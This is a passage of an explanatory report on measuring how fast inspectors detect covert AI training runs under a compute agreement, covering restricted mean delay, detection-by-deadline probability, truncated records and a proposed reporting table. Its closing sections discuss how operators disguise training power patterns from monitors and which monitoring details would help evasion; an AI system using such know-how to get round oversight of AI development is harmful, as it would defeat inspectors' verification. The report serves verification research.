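This is the average time that a patient stays alive within the first $t^*$ years, or that a covert run stays undetected within the first $t^*$ hours or days. In the staged exercise, it is 38 days out of 60. We calculated that figure by adding up the areas of the rectangles under the curve, the method in *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials*. Royston and Parmar think adding the areas directly may be unreliable and prefer to fit a smooth curve first.

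In the power study, the published percentages place the restricted mean detection delay over 24 hours between 4.2 and 8.3 hours for the more effective disguise. For the less effective version, which the detector always flagged within six hours, the restricted mean is between 0.4 and 1.8 hours. The better disguise therefore gives the operator, on average, 2.4 to 7.9 more undetected hours in the first day. The means of the flagged runs alone would not establish a difference, because their possible ranges overlap.

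Royston and Parmar insist that researchers state the horizon, and the power study shows why. With 93% extra compute for the disguise, the 29-day run on 10,000 H100s takes about 56 days. If the 25 hardest runs stayed undetected throughout, they alone would contribute

$$\frac{25}{200} \times 56 = 7 \text{ days}$$

to a restricted mean over 56 days. The same detector therefore has an average of a few hours over one horizon and about a week over the other. The choice can also change which of two detectors looks better, as the penalty for a miss did for detectors A and B. An inspectorate should choose the horizon before it sees the results, and the time the violator needs is a natural choice.

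### The probability of detection by a deadline

Sometimes an average is the wrong kind of measure altogether. Marianne Frisen, a Swedish statistician, worked on monitoring a baby's heart during labour, where an alarm is useful only if doctors still have time to act. Frisen (2002), in *Statistical Surveillance. Optimality and Methods*, recommends a different measure for such cases, the probability of successful detection. If the change comes after reading $\nu$, the alarm comes at $T$ and rescuers have time $d$, it is

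$$P(T - \nu \le d \mid T > \nu)$$

The power study's 44%, 75% and 87% are estimates of this probability for deadlines of one, six and 24 hours. A deadline of 56 days would raise it to at most 87.5%, because the other 25 runs would stay undetected.

*Sense Less, Miss Less* (2026), a paper on detecting movement by radio, counts an alarm as a success only if it comes before both the deadline and the end of the event. An alarm shortly after the event ends counts as neither a success nor a false alarm. An inspectorate could adopt the same rule, which would suit covert training. An alarm that came only a week after a training run ended would then lower the inspectorate's sensitivity without raising its false-alarm rate.

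A deadline can also change which detector is best. In *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, Tajer and Heydari (2026) study rules that maximise the chance of an alarm within a fixed number of readings after the change, for a given average run length. The Shewhart chart is best only when the window is one reading. For longer windows, they judge a rule by its chance of success at a randomly encountered change, and the best rule is a version of Shiryaev–Roberts that considers only recent starting dates for the change.

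With a three-day window, the statistic for the ten readings in the earlier CUSUM example would be about 26 on day 10, compared with 131 for the ordinary version. The windowed version excludes training runs that began before day 8, because an alarm on day 10 would be too late to count for them. The best alarm threshold also depends on the latest readings, because it may be better to wait another day when they look promising.

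Tajer and Heydari show that a fixed threshold is good enough once the window grows well beyond $(\log \gamma)/D$, the approximate delay from the log-over-divergence law. This delay is 16.4 days in the factory example, so an inspectorate with a one-week deadline might need a different detector from one with two months.

The probability of success may also depend on how long the monitor had been running when the violation began. Frisen notes that quality-control engineers usually measure delay for a change that coincides with the start of monitoring, and seldom mention this assumption. Frisen constructs a rule that is almost perfect by that measure but very bad at detecting any later change. The power study also started its test when training started. If the test had already been running for a long time without a violation, the delay could have been months instead of an hour. Anyone reporting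 a delay should state how long the monitor had been running when the violation began.

### Records that contain only detected violations

In a simulation or staged exercise, the evaluator knows how many violations there were, but a historical record contains only those found before the record closed. Statisticians call such records right-truncated. The undetected cases are missing, so the evaluator can't include them in a Kaplan–Meier curve. Epoch AI faces this problem with chip smuggling and thinks the true total is probably higher because much smuggling goes undetected.

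Suppose the time to detect a covert programme follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $\mu = 5$ years, and the record closes $c = 5$ years after each programme began. Inspectors will have found 63% of the programmes by then, with an average delay of

$$\mu - \frac{c}{e^{c/\mu} - 1} = 5 - \frac{5}{e - 1} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}$$

The record would make detection look more than twice as fast as it is. If programmes instead began at a steady rate over the five years before the record closed, inspectors would have found only 37% of them, after an average delay of 1.4 years.

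Truncation can also create a false impression of progress. Programmes that began one year before the record closed appear in it only if inspectors found them within a year, so their average delay is about six months. An inspectorate that compared them with older programmes might conclude that it now detects programmes four times as fast.

Early COVID-19 data had the same problem. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) examined 304 people in England who had died by 5 April 2020, an average of 7.1 days after their symptoms began. Correcting for truncation raised the estimated mean to between 19 and 36 days, depending on the method.

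### Corrections for truncation

One way to correct the estimate is to assume a shape for the distribution of delays, such as exponential or gamma, and find the parameters that best explain the observed cases, given that each delay had to be short enough to enter the record. A delay $t$ that could have been at most $c$ contributes $f(t)/F(c)$ to the likelihood, where $f$ is the density of the delays and $F(c)$ is the share no longer than $c$. In the five-year example, an observed average of 2.1 years gives an estimated true mean of about five years.

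However, the estimated true mean is very sensitive to the observed average. An observed average of 2.3 years would imply a true mean of about ten years, and any observed average above 2.5 years would imply no finite mean. With 20 detected programmes, the observed average has a standard error of about 0.3 years, so the data would be compatible with any true mean above roughly two years.

Another correction also models when violations begin. This uses more of the information in the data, but the estimates can be badly wrong if the model is wrong. The estimates of 36 days in the COVID-19 example came from assuming that new cases were growing by 14% a day, whereas the data suggested 11%. Estimates that didn't rely on the 14% figure were about 19 days. Inspectors would know even less about how the number of covert programmes changes from year to year.

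A third approach avoids assuming a shape by applying the Kaplan–Meier method backwards, from the longest delays to the shortest. According to *On a simple estimation of the proportional odds model under right truncation*, Lagakos and colleagues used this reversal to study AIDS caused by blood transfusions. Suppose a three-year record contains 21 violations:

| Year the violation began | Found the same year | Found one year later | Found two years later |
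|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | too late for the record |
| Third | 4 | too late for the record | too late for the record |

Inspectors found 12 of the 21, or 57%, in the year they began. But only the first row could contain a two-year delay, and there it applies to 3 cases in 10. Among the 14 cases in the first two rows with a shorter delay, 6 took one year. The corrected share found in the same year is

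$$\left(1 - \frac{3}{10}\right)\left(1 - \frac{6}{14}\right) = 40\%$$

This is 40% of the violations that inspectors find within the three-year limit. Seaman and colleagues emphasise that the data can't show how many cases have delays too long for the record to contain. In this example, there might be no violations with delays over three years, or there might be thousands. A fitted curve can provide an estimate, but only by assuming that its shape continues beyond the data, and a good fit to the short delays is no evidence that it does. The assumption would be especially doubtful for covert training, because a few very well-hidden programmes could have much longer delays than the rest.

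These methods also usually assume that delays don't depend on when the violation began. *Potential adjustment methodology for missing data and reporting delay*, a paper about HIV reports in Europe, explains that no method can allow for arbitrary changes over time without further assumptions. The delay in detecting covert training would probably change as inspectors install better sensors and operators adopt better disguises. Corrected figures from historical records are therefore useful mainly as a warning that the uncorrected ones are too low. Charniga and colleagues recommend publishing both the corrected and uncorrected figures.

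### Uncertain dates and small samples

Investigators may know the start of a run only to within several weeks. In the invented warehouse case, they could say only that the delay to the alarm was between 26 and 50 days. Charniga and colleagues advise against replacing such a range with its midpoint, here 38 days, because this can bias the results. If the deadline were 30 days, using the midpoint would also count the case as a definite failure, even though the alarm may have come in time.

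A better method keeps the whole interval. If every start date in the range is equally likely, the case contributes

$$\frac{1}{24} \int_{26}^{50} f(u)\, du$$

to the likelihood, the average of the density over all the possible delays. *Estimation of the Actual Incidence of Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19) in Emergent Hotspots* gives a formula of this kind for cases where both dates are uncertain, and another that also corrects for truncation. The assumption that all dates are equally likely gets weaker as the range gets longer. An operator with thousands of idle chips would probably start soon after the power came on, which would make the longer delays more likely. A simple check is to calculate the results twice, once with the earliest possible start dates and once with the latest.

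Small samples add further uncertainty. In the staged exercise, the estimated share detected by day 30 is 45%, but with only ten runs the 95% confidence interval extends from 19% to 81%. The estimated median delay is 50 days, but its interval starts at three days and has no upper limit within the 60-day exercise. An inspectorate that reported only the median would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

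The 200 runs in the power study give much narrower intervals: 37–51% detected within an hour, 69–80% within six hours and 82–91% within a day. The true median for such simulations could therefore be slightly under an hour, and the 90th percentile just under a day. These intervals cover only random variation between simulated runs, not differences between simulated and real data centres, which could easily matter more.

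### A table for reporting delays

There appears to be no standard format for reporting how long it takes to detect covert training. The table below is a proposed format, with one row filled in from the power study and two rows still mostly unknown.

| Violation size | Onset and detection events | Concealment assumed | False-alarm rate | Detected by deadline | Median | 90th percentile | Never detected | Time the violator needs | Source of evidence |
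|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run using 90% of a site's AI load (chips and FLOP unknown) | Start of run to alarm, with a fresh test | Best of the disguises tested | 0.1% per run (3 in 2,000 simulated days) | 44% in 1 hour, 75% in 6 hours, 87% in 24 hours | 1–6 hours | Over 24 hours | About 12.5% | Unknown | Simulation |
| 10,000 H100s at one undeclared site | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 29 days for $10^{25}$ FLOP | Unknown |
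| National project with 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI computing | Unknown | Competent national effort | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Over a decade for 1.5%, by one forecast | Expert estimate of project size |

Even the most complete row doesn't give the size of the violation. Kimpson and colleagues scaled their simulated power readings to a single chip, because detection in their model depends on the size of the workload relative to the meter's noise. An inspectorate therefore can't tell from the results whether a run of 1,000 chips would be as easy to detect as one of 100,000. It also can't compare the delay with the time the violator needs, which depends on the number of chips.

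The last row comes from the AI Futures Project's forecast for a future agreement. *Additional research for Plan A* discusses an estimate of the covert project's size but gives no matching detection delay. The AI Futures Project's researchers are very uncertain about covert projects but think further work could significantly improve the analysis.

Each size needs its own row because an average over all sizes depends on the mix of violations. Suppose a monitor always takes 5 days to detect a large run and 100 days to detect a small one. If nine of ten violations are large one year and five of ten the next, the average delay rises from 14.5 days to 52.5, although the monitor hasn't changed. Charniga and colleagues recommend separate estimates, or a model that includes the groups, when there is enough data and reason to expect the groups to differ.

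The false-alarm rate and the detection figures have to come from the same test. Kimpson and colleagues also tried a rule that counts high-scoring windows at one preset time. If inspectors applied it after one hour, six hours and 24 hours, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate each time, the total rate could be as high as 0.3%. The shares in the table come from one continuous test, so its one false-alarm limit covers all three deadlines.

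Results from simulations, staged exercises and real cases should also be reported in separate rows. Watkins and colleagues concluded that no single approach to evaluating outbreak detection meets every need, and recommended using several. Averaging simulated and real results would hide any disagreement between them, and that disagreement might be the best sign that the simulations are wrong.

### How much to publish

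A completed table would help governments decide whether to trust an agreement, but it would also help an operator decide how to break it. The strongest reason to publish it is that outsiders can then find mistakes. Charniga and colleagues want researchers to share their data and code so that others can check the results and combine them with later studies. An inspectorate that kept its methods secret would be asking rival governments to trust its own assessment of its performance.

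Publishing the chance of detection can also deter operators. Under the simple deterrence model, if detection always stops the run and denies the operator any gain, an 87% chance of detection deters anyone whose gain is less than about 6.7 times the penalty. An operator who wrongly believed the chance was 50% would go ahead whenever the gain exceeded the penalty. Publishing a figure of 30% for a weak monitor could instead encourage operators who had assumed the chance was higher. If an inspectorate published only its high figures, operators could guess that the missing ones were low.

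Technical details carry a greater risk. Kimpson and colleagues point out that an operator who knew which power rhythms at a site the inspectors had listed as harmless could change the rhythm of training to match one. In the repeated contest between disguises and a chip-telemetry classifier, the retrained classifier detected unfamiliar disguises least often in the round where the attacker could examine its internals.

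Some clues remain useful after everyone knows about them. Epoch AI told 404 Media that it estimates a data centre's power from satellite images by identifying the type of cooling and counting the cooling units and their fans. An operator who reads this can try to hide the equipment, but the heat still has to leave the building. A list of harmless rhythms doesn't rely on a physical constraint like this, so it loses much of its value once an operator has seen it.

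It is therefore better to publish the summary table than the alarm thresholds, site lists or successful disguises. A determined operator could probably estimate much of the table anyway by buying a meter and running tests, but honest governments would have no other convenient source. Outside researchers can't fix weaknesses they don't know about, so inspectors could give some researchers confidential access to the withheld details, as long as they don't work for a potential violator.

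Sharing the details only with member governments would not solve the problem, since one of them may be the violator. The inspectorate would have to keep some information from its own members, who would have to agree to this in advance.

Records of real cases need similar care. In the warehouse case, the alarm came five days after the October meter readings arrived. If the inspectorate published both dates, other operators could work out which channel had detected the run and how often its data came in. Epidemiologists sometimes protect patients by counting days from an undisclosed date or by giving wider date ranges, as Charniga and colleagues describe. An inspectorate could report that the alarm came 20 to 60 days after the run began, instead of 26 to 50. Researchers could still use the case in a delay curve, but they could no longer tell whether it met a 55-day deadline.
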